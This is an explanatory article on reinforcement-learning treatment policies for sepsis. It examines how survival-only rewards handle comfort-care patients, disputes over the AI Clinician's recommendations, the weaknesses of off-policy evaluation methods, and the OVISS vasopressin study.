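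The rule probably misses a fair number of patients, partly because of its 24-hour limit. In 43 French units, the median time to death in intensive care was one day after doctors withdrew treatment and two days after they withheld it, according to *Withholding or withdrawal of treatment under French rules*. A patient whose vasopressors stop at the end of the record and who dies two days later stays in the training data, and the death counts against the last doses.

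The rule also misses patients whose doctors agree to continue a vasopressor without raising the dose, because the drug never stops. It misses anyone who was never on vasopressors. In an older European study described in *End-of-Life Practices in the Intensive Care Unit*, 59% of patients were receiving vasopressors when doctors first limited their treatment. Some of the others may have had them earlier, so the share the rule misses for this reason may be smaller than 41%.

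Ji and colleagues describe a patient who would be hard to classify under any such rule. He arrived after collapsing, with pneumonia and a large lung mass that turned out to be cancer. Doctors treated him fully throughout the recorded period and gradually reduced his vasopressors. Twelve days after the record ended, he, his family and his doctors decided on comfort care, and he died soon afterwards. The rule did not exclude him. Ji and colleagues used his record for testing, but a patient like him in the training data would bring a reward of −100, which the program would attribute to doses of fluid and vasopressor given nearly two weeks before that decision. Excluding such a patient would also be questionable, because he received full treatment for the whole of the record.

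Spear and colleagues note that later sepsis studies still exclude palliative patients as part of the standard design. Excluding these patients would not always solve the problem, even if every one of them could be identified. Removing all 40 comfort-care patients works in the example because they were no sicker than the rest.

Suppose instead that doctors switch the 40 patients doing worst on the low dose, out of 100, to comfort care. Of these 40, 32 would have died even with full treatment, and 18 of the other 60 die. The two doses are still equally good, since 50 of 100 patients would have died on either. But excluding the 40 leaves 18 deaths among 60 patients, or 30%, and the low dose now looks 40 points better. In eICU, an entry for full therapy preceded 62% of first-day comfort-care orders, so this kind of switch is common.

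### Using the orders themselves

Care-plan entries in eICU record whether a patient is to have full therapy, no resuscitation, partial withdrawal of treatment or comfort measures only, so researchers don't have to guess this from the drug data. Nyambod and colleagues found such an entry within 24 hours for 96% of admissions. They used the entries to compare hospitals' death rates, but a treatment policy could include them in its state.

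Entries that record treatment limits contain information that a severity score lacks. After adjustment for predicted mortality, the odds of dying in hospital were 2.6 times as high for patients with a resuscitation limit as for patients under full therapy, and 15 times as high for patients on comfort measures only. In the same analysis, advanced cancer raised the odds by only 15%.

If the state included the aim of care, the program in the example would find that the two doses do equally well under full treatment. For comfort-care patients, it would have data only on the low dose, and a method like the AI Clinician's, which discards rare treatments, would keep them on that dose. Adding the aim of care to the state is better than excluding patients because it keeps all of them in the data.

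But it has practical problems. Half of the first-day comfort-care orders came more than 11 hours after admission, so the program would have to update the entry at each step. Comfort-care patients made up only 0.6% of admissions, too few to spread over hundreds of states.

Orders to limit treatment also mean different things. A patient who doesn't want CPR may still want vasopressors and a ventilator. In eICU, 29% of patients with a resuscitation limit were on a ventilator on the first day, compared with 24% of those under full therapy. The fifth of units that recorded the most limits did so 2.9 times as often as the fifth that recorded the fewest, even after weighting to make their patients similar. Depending on the hospital, the same entry may reflect a patient's firm wish or a doctor's routine.

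Adding comfort-care orders to the data corrects only the program's estimate of how treatment affects survival. If the reward for a death remains −100, the program will still recommend the dose it estimates is most likely to keep a comfort-care patient alive, even though it lacks good data on which dose that is.

### Patients who leave for a hospice

Under a reward for discharge, such as the one Liu, Greenstein and colleagues use, the program receives +1 if a woman is discharged to a hospice and dies there three days later. It would have received −1 if she had stayed and died on the ward.

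Quite a few patients with treatment limits leave hospital alive. Of the 878 patients in eICU who had an order for comfort measures only on the first day, 227 (26%) did. In the worldwide study, one in five of all patients with limits did. Some of these patients recovered, but neither study reports how many went to a hospice.

Suppose 19 of the 38 dying comfort-care patients in the example move to a hospice. The hospital then records 49 deaths on the low dose, which looks 2 points better than the high dose. If all 38 move, the hospital records only 30 deaths, and the low dose looks 40 points better. A program can therefore favor more or less of the drug, given the same treatments and results, depending on whether the town has a hospice with free beds.

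The AI Clinician's training reward used 90-day mortality, but its evaluation used in-hospital mortality. A patient who was discharged to hospice and died within 90 days therefore counted as −100 in training and +100 in testing, so some of the estimated benefit could come from patients who died shortly after leaving the hospital.

Discounting makes this worse for systems that reward discharge. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of +100, a transfer to a hospice two steps from now has a discounted value of 98, while a full recovery that takes 18 steps has a value of 83. Following patients for 90 days removes the error, but then a planned death in a hospice scores the same as a death that doctors tried to prevent.

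### Whether the learned policies are aggressive

The best evidence that a learned policy can be aggressive comes from Ji and colleagues, who rebuilt the AI Clinician from its released code using 20,090 admissions. They looked for states in which it recommended actions doctors rarely took. They then read the medical notes of patients who had been in those states and used the model to simulate what would happen to them.

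In one state, patients' measurements are mostly normal. Doctors most often gave these patients no vasopressor and 30 mL of fluid over four hours, which is barely enough to keep a drip open. They made this choice about a quarter of the time. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor dose of 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

A woman recovering from heart bypass surgery was in this state. Her doctors had stopped or greatly reduced fluid and vasopressors and were giving her drugs to remove excess fluid. The policy would have restarted both treatments, which Ji and colleagues think would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs. She went home in good condition five days after the operation.

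The policy's advice for this state was based on six patients, all of whom had received the larger doses and survived. Of the 161 patients who had received the most common treatment, 13 (8%) died. If the larger doses made no difference, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. The AI Clinician's safeguard discards only treatments seen fewer than five times, so it allows a treatment with this little evidence.

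Ji and colleagues then examined the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely chosen the recommended treatment. These states made up 26% of the training data, and each recommendation was based on about six observations on average. In 99 of the states, the most common treatment included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended vasopressors in 87, and in 49 of those the dose was in the upper half of the doses doctors gave.

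The model also predicted implausibly quick recoveries. Among simulated patients who were discharged and survived, 53% were still on vasopressors when they left, compared with 5% in the real records. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and watch them before they leave intensive care. Ji and colleagues trace part of the problem to the code, which treats patients who are still in the unit when the record stops as if their stay had ended there. The model therefore learns that a very sick patient on high doses might be discharged at any moment.

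*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by the system's designers (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), however, describes a strategy of giving less fluid and giving low-dose vasopressors to more patients. Most patients for whom the AI Clinician recommends a vasopressor would get less than 0.22 micrograms per kilogram per minute. In 513 of the model's 750 patient states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. The designers also point to a trial in which early norepinephrine controlled shock more often.

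Both accounts can be right. Komorowski and colleagues describe the policy as a whole, while Ji and colleagues deliberately picked out the strangest recommendations of a rebuilt model, which may differ in detail from the original. But the 5% figure leaves 237 states in which doctors seldom did what the policy recommended.

Whether giving less fluid and more vasopressor is more aggressive overall depends on which effects one counts. It avoids the harm of excess fluid, but patients on vasopressors generally have to stay in intensive care.

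Other policies recommend too little treatment. The policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained on a survival reward tended to give the sickest patients minimal treatment. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) built their own version from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluid and vasopressors. Their policy recommended neither for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended 65 mm Hg for hours. They also warn that four-hour steps and a reward based only on survival could teach a program to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure, which is closer to what Ji and colleagues later found.

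Komorowski and colleagues reply that Jeter's version used different patients and a different model, and that one patient proves little. They add that this patient's doctors tolerated a blood pressure of 50 for more than ten hours and hardly increased the vasopressor. They suspect that something outside the data explains the doctors' restraint, and that the patient perhaps should have been excluded. A decision to limit treatment could explain it, but neither team reports checking for one.

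The same flaw could produce both overly aggressive and overly timid advice. A program that picks the treatment with the highest estimate will often pick one that few patients received, because small samples give the most extreme estimates. When nearly all patients get no vasopressor, the rare treatments involve giving some, so the advice looks aggressive. The advice looks timid when nearly all patients get high doses, because the rare treatments are then lower doses. This would explain why the bypass patient was offered too much and the sickest patients too little.

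The aggressive advice Ji and colleagues found is also poor evidence for the comfort-care mechanism, because their main example is a state of fairly healthy patients, few of whom would have been on comfort care. None of these teams retrained a policy with treatment limits included in the state to see how its doses changed, so nobody knows how much those limits contribute to aggressive recommendations. Policies trained on other rewards can also favor earlier drug treatment. Kalimouttou and colleagues used a mixed reward, and their policy recommended vasopressin more often and sooner than doctors gave it.

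### No option for comfort care

The AI Clinician chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. None of them is comfort care, which involves actively treating pain, breathlessness and distress. The lowest combination gives neither fluid nor vasopressor, and the program recommends it both for a man well enough to leave intensive care and for one who is dying. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* presents a newer test problem in which a program can adjust oxygen, vasopressors and fluid continuously, but it has no comfort-care action either.

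Comfort care would be easy to add as an option, but a program with a mortality-only reward would almost never choose it. In the 200-patient example, comfort care has a 5% chance of survival and a value of −90, compared with 0 for full treatment. Even when every option ends in death, discounting the penalty for death favors the option that delays it longest. The program could recommend comfort care only if the reward gave some value to a death without prolonged treatment, and someone would have to set that value.

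### Unwanted care and the protection that consent gives

Aggressive care isn't necessarily unwanted. The bypass patient didn't need the extra fluid and vasopressor, but nothing in her notes suggests that she would have refused them on principle. Ji and colleagues judged the policy's doses against the medical record, not against what patients wanted, and neither they nor the other teams report a patient who received unwanted treatment because of a program. The claim that such programs would lead to unwanted care is an inference from the facts that the reward counts every death alike and that many patients who die have a limit on their treatment.

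The inference also depends on some patients refusing what the program recommends, and the number of treatment limits is a poor measure of how many would. Swedish doctors gave the patient's wishes as a reason for only 6.7% of the limits they set in intensive care. They cited acute illness in 77% and chronic illness in 62%, and could give more than one reason. They consulted the patient in 12.5% of cases and the family in 34%. Many patients can't be consulted. In German units, only 13% of patients with limits could make decisions, and 29% had an advance directive, according to *End-of-life practices in 11 German intensive care units*.

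Defenders of these systems argue, with good reason, that consent and treatment limits bind the doctor whatever a program recommends. If a patient has refused vasopressors, the doctor can't start norepinephrine just because a program recommends it. Komorowski and colleagues intend the AI Clinician only to support doctors' decisions, and wrote in 2019 that it was not ready for clinical use. On this view, a survival reward is harmless for patients with treatment limits, because the doctor ignores any advice that conflicts with those limits.

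If an order to limit treatment explicitly covers a drug, a hospital could program the system to make no recommendation once the order is in the record. But most orders don't restrict vasopressors, so a recommendation for a high dose usually doesn't violate them. A frail 85-year-old man who has refused resuscitation could therefore receive several more days of intensive care that he never discussed with anyone.

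The program could also affect whether doctors set a limit at all. Most limits rest on a judgment that the patient is unlikely to recover, and a survival estimate could change that judgment. In every simulation that Ji and colleagues ran for the man with lung cancer, he was alive at 90 days. A doctor who saw those results might have put off the conversation that led to comfort care. No one has tested whether doctors would react this way, and many would distrust a forecast that ignored the tumor.

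Timing also limits the protection. Komorowski and colleagues chose 90-day survival as the reward because it is "what matters to patients", which is a fair guess about most people in the first hours of shock. Among the Swedish patients who arrived without a treatment limit and later had one, half had it set more than 12 hours after arrival. By then, a system that gives advice every four hours would have made three recommendations that assumed the patient wanted full treatment.

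## Estimating a policy's benefit from past patients

Testing a policy on patients could harm them, so researchers usually estimate its benefit from past patients whom doctors treated without it. They call this off-policy evaluation. The AI Clinician's implausibly high score of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors, came from such an estimate.

### Comparing patients whose doses matched the advice

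The simplest method compares the doses each patient received with the doses the policy would have recommended. If *d*ₜ is the dose given at step *t*, *d*ₜ* the recommended dose and *T* the number of steps, the patient's average dose gap is

$$g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(d_t - d_t^{*}\right)$$

Researchers then sort patients by their gap and work out the mortality at each size of gap:

$$M(g) = \frac{\text{deaths among patients with a gap near } g}{\text{all patients with a gap near } g}$$

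If mortality is lowest when the difference between the given and recommended doses is near zero, and rises on both sides, the graph is U-shaped and the policy appears to have found the right dose. The AI Clinician's designers published graphs of this kind. In their test hospitals, patients received close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time and close to the recommended fluid dose 36% of the time.

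A useless policy can produce the same graph. Suppose a policy recommends no vasopressor for anyone, so each patient's gap is the dose they received. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients. If 10% of untreated patients die, 25% of those on a low dose and 50% of those on a high dose, mortality is lowest at a gap of zero and rises as the gap grows. The pattern would appear whether the drug helps, harms or does nothing.

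Gottesman and colleagues drew these graphs for three policies: one learned from MIMIC-III, one that picks doses at random and one that never treats. All three had similar shapes, and the vasopressor graphs were indistinguishable. The random policy does well because of how researchers divide doses into levels. Each nonzero level covers a quarter of the nonzero doses doctors gave. Since most doses are small and a few are very large, all but the top level lie close to zero on the graph, so for most recommendations the gap is again roughly the dose the patient received.

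Averaging the differences between given and recommended doses adds another error. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that a patient who got a litre more fluid than the policy recommended, and later a litre less, counts as having followed it perfectly. They redrew the graphs using the total size of the differences, regardless of direction. This fixes the averaging error but not the confounding, because sicker patients still get larger doses.

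The AI Clinician's graphs also differed between databases. Jeter and colleagues point out that receiving up to 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended was associated with nearly double the mortality in MIMIC-III but with no difference in the test hospitals. Komorowski and colleagues reply that the MIMIC-III test set had only 3,417 patients, so its graph is noisy at the extremes, and that trials have not settled whether restricting fluid is harmful. That is a fair defense of the program, but it also means the graphs can't confirm its fluid doses.

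### Weighted importance sampling

Importance sampling tries to make the doctors' patients resemble the patients a hospital would have had under the policy. It gives each patient a weight that compares how likely the policy and the doctors were to choose the treatments the patient received:

$$w_i = \frac{e_1}{b_1}\times\frac{e_2}{b_2}\times\dots\times\frac{e_T}{b_T}$$

Here *e*ₜ is the policy's probability of giving the treatment that patient *i* received at step *t*, and *b*ₜ is the doctors' probability of giving it, which researchers estimate from the records. The weight is the product of these ratios over the whole stay. Weighted importance sampling then averages the patients' returns *G*, using these weights:

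$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The next table has four invented patients with two steps each. The policy always gives the same treatment in a given state, so its probability is 1 for that treatment and 0 for any other.

| Patient | Received the recommended treatments? | Doctors' probability of choosing them | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Both times | 0.5, then 0.5 | 4 | +100 |
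| Ben | Both times | 0.2, then 0.25 | 20 | −100 |
| Carla | Both times | 0.8, then 0.5 | 2.5 | +100 |
| David | Only once | – | 0 | +100 |

Only one patient in 20 in Ben's position would have received both recommended treatments, so he counts as 20 patients. David is excluded. The estimated value is (400 − 2,000 + 250) ÷ 26.5, or about −51. If Ben had survived, the estimate would have been +100.

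The older, unweighted version divides by the number of patients instead of the total weight. Here that gives −338, which is impossible on a scale from −100 to +100. Dividing by the total weight keeps the estimate within range but introduces some bias, which shrinks as the number of patients grows. When Gottesman and colleagues tried unweighted methods on sepsis data, the estimates fell outside the possible range by many orders of magnitude. They see this as a reason to distrust the weighted versions too, since those use the same weights.

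The method is attractive because it does not need a model of how patients respond to drugs. It still needs accurate probabilities for the doctors' choices and records that contain every important confounder.

### How few patients remain

Suppose doctors agree with a fixed policy half the time at each of 18 steps, independently from one step to the next. The chance that a patient matches the policy throughout is

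$$0.5^{18} = \frac{1}{262{,}144}$$

A database of 20,000 such patients would contain 0.08 matching patients on average, so probably none. The expected number of matches rises quickly with closer agreement or shorter stays.

| Agreement at each step | Expected matches among 20,000 patients, 18 steps | Expected matches among 20,000 patients, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08 | 1,250 |
| 70% | 33 | 4,802 |
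| 90% | 3,002 | 13,122 |

Agreement at one step is not independent of agreement at the next, because the treatment of a stable patient who needs no drugs may match the policy for many steps in a row. More patients therefore match than the calculation suggests, but most are easy cases. In the data that Gottesman and colleagues used, only 25 of 3,855 test patients kept a weight above zero under the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 steps for all patients. Even under a policy that always gives the doctors' most common treatment, only 167 patients kept a weight above zero.

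Counting the nonzero weights can still be too generous, because a few patients may carry most of the weight. The usual measure of effective sample size allows for this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of patients when all the weights are the same, and it falls to 1 when one patient has all the weight. For the four invented patients it is 26.5² ÷ 422.25, or about 1.7. If all 25 real patients had counted equally and 20% had died, the margin of error on mortality would have been about 16 percentage points either way. On the scale from −100 to +100, that is 31 points, more than the advantage reported for the AI Clinician.

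The effective sample size can be small even when a policy makes few decisions. Rhee's stroke policies made two decisions with six options each, and the effective sample size was only 0.21% of the patients. Doctors chose the most common option 35 times as often as the rarest, so patients who got a rare treatment received very large weights. Rhee rejected importance sampling for that study.

To avoid weights of zero, the AI Clinician's designers tested a softened version of the policy, which gives the recommended treatment 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% among the other 24. Every patient then has some weight, though often very little. If doctors choose the recommended treatment half the time and a particular alternative a quarter of the time, choosing that alternative once makes a patient's weight about 1,200 times smaller than following the recommendation would have. Choosing it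 twice makes the weight more than a million times smaller.

The result seems to have depended on few patients, judging from the published figures. To measure the uncertainty, the designers redrew the test patients at random 2,000 times, and the middle half of the resulting estimates ran from 84.3 to 87.7. With a discount of 0.99, a survivor's return is 84.3 if the reward comes 17 steps after the first, and about 87.8 if it comes after 13. Estimates would cluster at such values if one or two survivors had most of the weight in most of the redrawn samples, though only the weights could confirm this.

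Some methods reduce the noise. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) rescales the weights at each decision instead of once for the whole stay. Gottesman and colleagues recommend policies that offer doctors several acceptable treatments, and others that stay close to current practice. Both kinds of policy keep more patients in the calculation, but one that stays close to current practice has less room to improve on it.

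### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Gottesman's team published the main warnings about this kind of evaluation several months before the AI Clinician was published. The team included three of the AI Clinician's designers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal. It divided its sepsis patients into training and test groups 50 times and scored the resulting policies with several methods. The learned policy scored higher than the doctors under a method that combined importance sampling with a model of patients' responses. Without the model, it no longer did, and the policy of never treating anyone scored best.

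A policy of never treating scores best because the only patients who match it are those who received neither fluid nor vasopressor, and they were healthier to begin with. Weighting should correct for this by giving a large weight to the few sick patients who went untreated, but it can't if the test group has no such patients.

Jeter and colleagues noticed the same result in the AI Clinician paper. Its designers had built 500 versions of the model, and in most of them a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. Jeter's team thought this "does not pass the smell test" and argued that the scoring method favored policies that avoid hard cases. If a patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score, but it barely affects the score of a policy that would have treated the patient differently, because the patient has almost no weight in that policy's score.

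Komorowski and colleagues replied in March 2019. They agree that the score for giving no drugs reflects only the healthiest patients, but deny that the AI Clinician's score benefits in the same way. If it did, they argue, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend no treatment, but it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. They add that the doctors' own choices are closer to giving no drugs than the AI Clinician's are, yet score lowest of the three. They also say that little can be inferred from hard cases where the policy and doctors disagree, whichever was right.

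The reply shows that the AI Clinician differs from the no-drug policy, but not that the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations were typical. A policy can recommend a lot of vasopressor and still get its score from patients who were likely to survive, if those are the patients whose doctors agreed with it. And if we can infer little from cases where doctors disagreed with the policy, we can't infer much about most of what it would change.

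Jeter's team overstated part of its case by describing importance sampling as a way of training the policy. The AI Clinician learned its doses by policy iteration, without importance weights. Its designers used the weights when they chose one of 500 versions by estimated score. Picking the highest of 500 noisy scores favors versions that scored well by chance, which is why they tested the winner on separate hospitals. That test corrects for chance in the selection but not for a bias that both databases share.

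The score was also sensitive to how the designers modeled the doctors. They kept one policy fixed and re-estimated the doctors' behavior 500 times, each time grouping patients into states differently. The policy's lower confidence bound stayed above the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of the runs, so its advantage was not clear in the other third.

Jeter's rebuilt version scored well too. In a group with 40% mortality, the doctors' treatment scored about 15 to 20 points and the best learned policy about 40, a score that corresponds to roughly 30% mortality. But the same policy recommended no treatment for one patient through hours of low blood pressure, so a high score does not guarantee sensible advice.

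Jeter and colleagues had also asked for evidence that the AI Clinician's model of patients fitted the data. The designers responded by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records, and the average stay was 14.5 steps, against 14.4. The model therefore fitted well for the kinds of treatment in its training data. The simulation did not test unfamiliar doses, for which Ji and colleagues later found that simulated patients left intensive care implausibly fast.

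Although their tone suggests a wider disagreement, both teams wanted the system tested prospectively before it was used to treat patients.

Later work found the problem beyond one system. *Position* (2024), which calls for a critical reassessment of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset. The ranking of the algorithms changed with the evaluation method and the reward, and some did worse than policies that chose treatments at random.

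### Fitted Q-evaluation

Many recent studies use fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates action values for one fixed policy π in repeated passes over the records. It doesn't need any patient's treatment to match the policy from beginning to end.

1. Start with a value of 0 for every treatment in every state.
2. For each recorded step, take the reward and add the discounted current value of the treatment that π would give in the next state. At the end of a record, use the reward alone.
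3. Fit a model that predicts these totals from the state and the treatment the patient received.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.
5. Average the values of the treatments that π would give to patients at the start of their records.

In symbols, each pass looks for the values *Q* that minimize

$$\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\Big(Q_{k+1}(s,a) - \big[\,r + \gamma\,Q_k\big(s',\pi(s')\big)\big]\Big)^2$$

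where *s*′ is the next state and *k* counts the passes. In the earlier example of the woman with pneumonia, the first pass would teach the model that the better state at step 3 is worth 60. The second would carry that back to step 2, where a little fluid with norepinephrine is worth 44.6. With 18 steps, the outcome takes 18 passes to reach the start of the longest records.

Fitted Q-evaluation resembles Q-learning, but it uses the treatment the policy would choose in the next state instead of the one with the highest estimated value, so it avoids favoring treatments with inflated estimates. Rhee compared its estimates with the values the learning programs had calculated for their own policies. Across about 450 training runs, the programs' values were 5 to 131 times as high.

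A patient who matched the policy at only seven of 18 steps still contributes information at every step. But the model has to extrapolate whenever the policy gives a treatment that few similar patients received, and the values of earlier steps depend on those extrapolations. The researcher sees no zero weights or tiny effective sample size that would reveal the problem. Gottesman and colleagues used a model of patients to estimate a value of about 70 for their learned policy. With their discount, even a group with no deaths would have scored only about 50 unless its stays were also much shorter.

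Fitted Q-evaluation also needs complete records, as importance sampling does. It produced Rhee's apparent improvement in stroke treatment, most of which disappeared after correction for how ill patients were on arrival.

Researchers often report estimates from several methods. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses four: simulated patients, fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a combination of the last two. If the estimates disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement is less informative because all four can be wrong in the same direction when the records omit a confounder. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) therefore treats agreement as a diagnostic check that does not justify the assumptions the methods share.

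### Harmful imitation that the scores missed

A policy can also score well by copying what doctors did for the wrong patients. Hangqi Ren and Junyi Liao presented an example in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, at the American Medical Informatics Association's symposium on November 8, 2026. The paper compares two programs trained on MIMIC-III. One learned to predict the doctors' next dose from inputs that included the earlier doses. The other was not given those doses and learned partly from estimated action values.

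The imitating program did better on the usual measures. Its average squared error in predicting doctors' doses was 0.0098, against 0.0742, and its fitted Q-evaluation score was 65.29, against 63.43. Ren and Liao then tested how each program's advice changed when they set lactate in the patients' records to each of 15 levels, from low to very high, and left everything else the same. As lactate rose, the second program steadily increased the recommended treatment, by about 10% in all. The imitating program cut it by about 15% at moderate to high levels and restored part of it at the extreme.

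In another test, Ren and Liao lowered blood pressure, first by itself and then while raising heart rate and lactate, as happens when shock gets worse. The second program raised vasopressors more steeply for the sicker patients. The imitating program responded almost identically in both cases. When they applied it to MIMIC-IV without retraining, it recommended less vasopressor for the sicker patients than for those with low blood pressure alone.

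Ren and Liao attribute this to comfort care. In the records, very high lactate often comes shortly before doctors withdraw treatment, so a program that copies doctors may learn to withdraw treatment when lactate is high. This explanation is plausible, but the two programs differ in several other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. The lactate test is also weaker evidence than the blood pressure test, because it combined fluid and vasopressor into one measure and giving less fluid to a patient with high lactate is sometimes defensible.

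The gap of 1.86 points in fitted Q-evaluation is slightly less than the sum of the two reported spreads, 1.10 and 0.84, so it is weak evidence that harmful policies tend to score higher. It does show that the score failed to reveal the harm. Changing a record and checking the policy's response requires no matching patients, and doctors can judge the result directly. But the test assumes that lactate can change while everything else stays the same, and it uses the guidelines as the standard, so a policy that really improved on them could fail. Ren and Liao themselves say that passing doesn't show that patients would do better.

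### When the test uses the training reward

Even if all these statistical problems were solved, the estimate would measure only what the reward includes. With the AI Clinician's rewards and no discount, the estimate from a sound method approaches 200*p* − 100 as the number of patients grows, where *p* here is the share of all patients who would survive under the policy.

This formula does not include disability. In the earlier comparison, treatment A saved 20 more patients per 1,000 than treatment B but left 210 severely disabled, compared with 68 under B. If doctors currently give B and a new policy recommends A, the policy scores 40 and the doctors score 36. The policy appears 4 points better, although 122 fewer patients per 1,000 make a good recovery. Doctors who chose B to spare patients severe disability would appear to be making a mistake.

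More records of the same kind would only strengthen this conclusion. With 1,000 patients on each treatment, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a careful researcher wouldn't draw a conclusion yet. With 100,000 on each, the margin is 0.8 points and the improvement looks certain. Testing the policy in another hospital wouldn't help if that hospital also recorded only deaths. Adding more laboratory values to the state would just make the survival estimates more accurate.

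To reveal the trade, researchers would need to score the policy on a second outcome. Importance sampling makes this easy, because the weights depend on the treatments and not on the reward. If *D*ᵢ is 1 for a patient who ends up severely disabled and 0 for anyone else, the estimated rate of severe disability under the policy is

$$\hat D = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,D_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In the example, this would give 21% under the new policy and 6.8% under the doctors. Fitted Q-evaluation can do the same if researchers rerun it with disability in place of the reward. The calculation needs no new theory and very little computing, but it requires a record of *D*ᵢ, which MIMIC and eICU do not contain.

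## Trials and bedside studies of what the policies recommend

A randomized trial assigns treatments by chance, so doctors' reasons for choosing a dose can't distort the comparison. Researchers can also follow survivors after they go home. As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned sepsis patients to a policy trained on survival. Two large trials published in 2026 tested the kind of advice these policies give. One compared earlier with later vasopressin, and the other compared early vasopressors with more fluid.

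### When to add vasopressin, according to OVISS

Vasopressin is a hormone that patients in septic shock often lack. Doctors usually add it at a fixed dose when norepinephrine alone isn't enough. In the OVISS (Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock) study, Kalimouttou and colleagues trained a program to choose when to start it. The program's task was simpler than the AI Clinician's because each hour, for up to five days, it only had to decide whether to start the drug.

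The OVISS team used the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, all already on norepinephrine. The system's reward combines mortality with blood pressure, norepinephrine dose and the SOFA score, using weights the team chose in advance. This mix favors vasopressin, which raises blood pressure and lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, which can also lower the SOFA score. Starting vasopressin can therefore increase the reward even if no additional patient survives.

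The team then compared the learned rule with doctors' decisions in 10,217 other patients at 227 American hospitals.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

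The rule recommends starting vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses for different patients, rather than at a fixed threshold of 0.20. The starting dose was 0.08 or less for a quarter of the patients it would treat, and at least 0.45 for another quarter. The inputs that influenced the rule most were the time since shock began, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate.

The odds of death were lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule's (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Weighted importance sampling also favored the rule. But in at least 56% of patients, the rule would have started vasopressin and doctors never did, so the records contain only these patients' outcomes without it. Even among the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it, doctors started it in the recommended hour only 14% of the time.

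### How well the association held up

Kalimouttou and colleagues checked their result for hidden confounding more thoroughly than most teams in this field. They calculated an E-value, the measure that Rhee used for the stroke policies. If *R* is the risk ratio, inverted when it is below 1, the formula is

$$E = R + \sqrt{R\,(R-1)}$$

Death was common in these patients, so an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.9. Its inverse, 1.11, gives the reported E-value of 1.46. An unmeasured cause linked to both the treatment and death by a factor of 1.46 could therefore explain the whole association. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would bring the confidence interval up to 1.

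These are not large factors for intensive care. In eICU, a resuscitation limit alone was associated with 2.6 times the odds of death. A doctor who has decided not to escalate a dying patient's treatment is unlikely to add a second vasopressor. The rule recommends one for nearly everybody, so not adding one would count as a departure. Kalimouttou and colleagues do not list treatment limits among the patient features they describe. Most limits don't cover vasopressors, so they may explain only part of the result. The team also had no data on the source of infection or when doctors controlled it.

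The team ran two further checks for associations that should not exist. In one, they tested whether following the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. It didn't, but this is weak reassurance. Sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd hours than in even ones, so the check could completely miss confounding by severity.

The other check replaced the learned rule with one that starts vasopressin two hours after shock begins, whatever the patient's condition. Agreement with this rule was not associated with fewer deaths (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30), which the team counts as a pass. OVISS's data therefore show no benefit from simply starting early, so any benefit would have to come from choosing the right hour for each patient.

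The association was also sensitive to the design. It lost statistical significance when the team used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward the same weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). This result is less concerning, because at 0.95 per hour an outcome a day away counts for only 29% of its full value, compared with 79% at 0.99, so the program is rewarded less for preventing later deaths. Adding hospital and unit characteristics to the analysis of the Pittsburgh data, the largest of the test sets, gave an odds ratio of 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01).

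None of these results reverses the finding, and a smaller effect could still be real. But nobody knows the correct weights for lactate and blood pressure, and doctors would want the benefit of a life-saving rule to persist when the time steps change from one hour to two. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. The OVISS team calls for randomized trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

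A small single-hospital study illustrates how easily following a rule can be associated with survival. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients under a local protocol for starting vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, and not before. In-hospital mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they didn't. Following this rule, which makes doctors wait for a norepinephrine dose above OVISS's median, was also associated with lower mortality.

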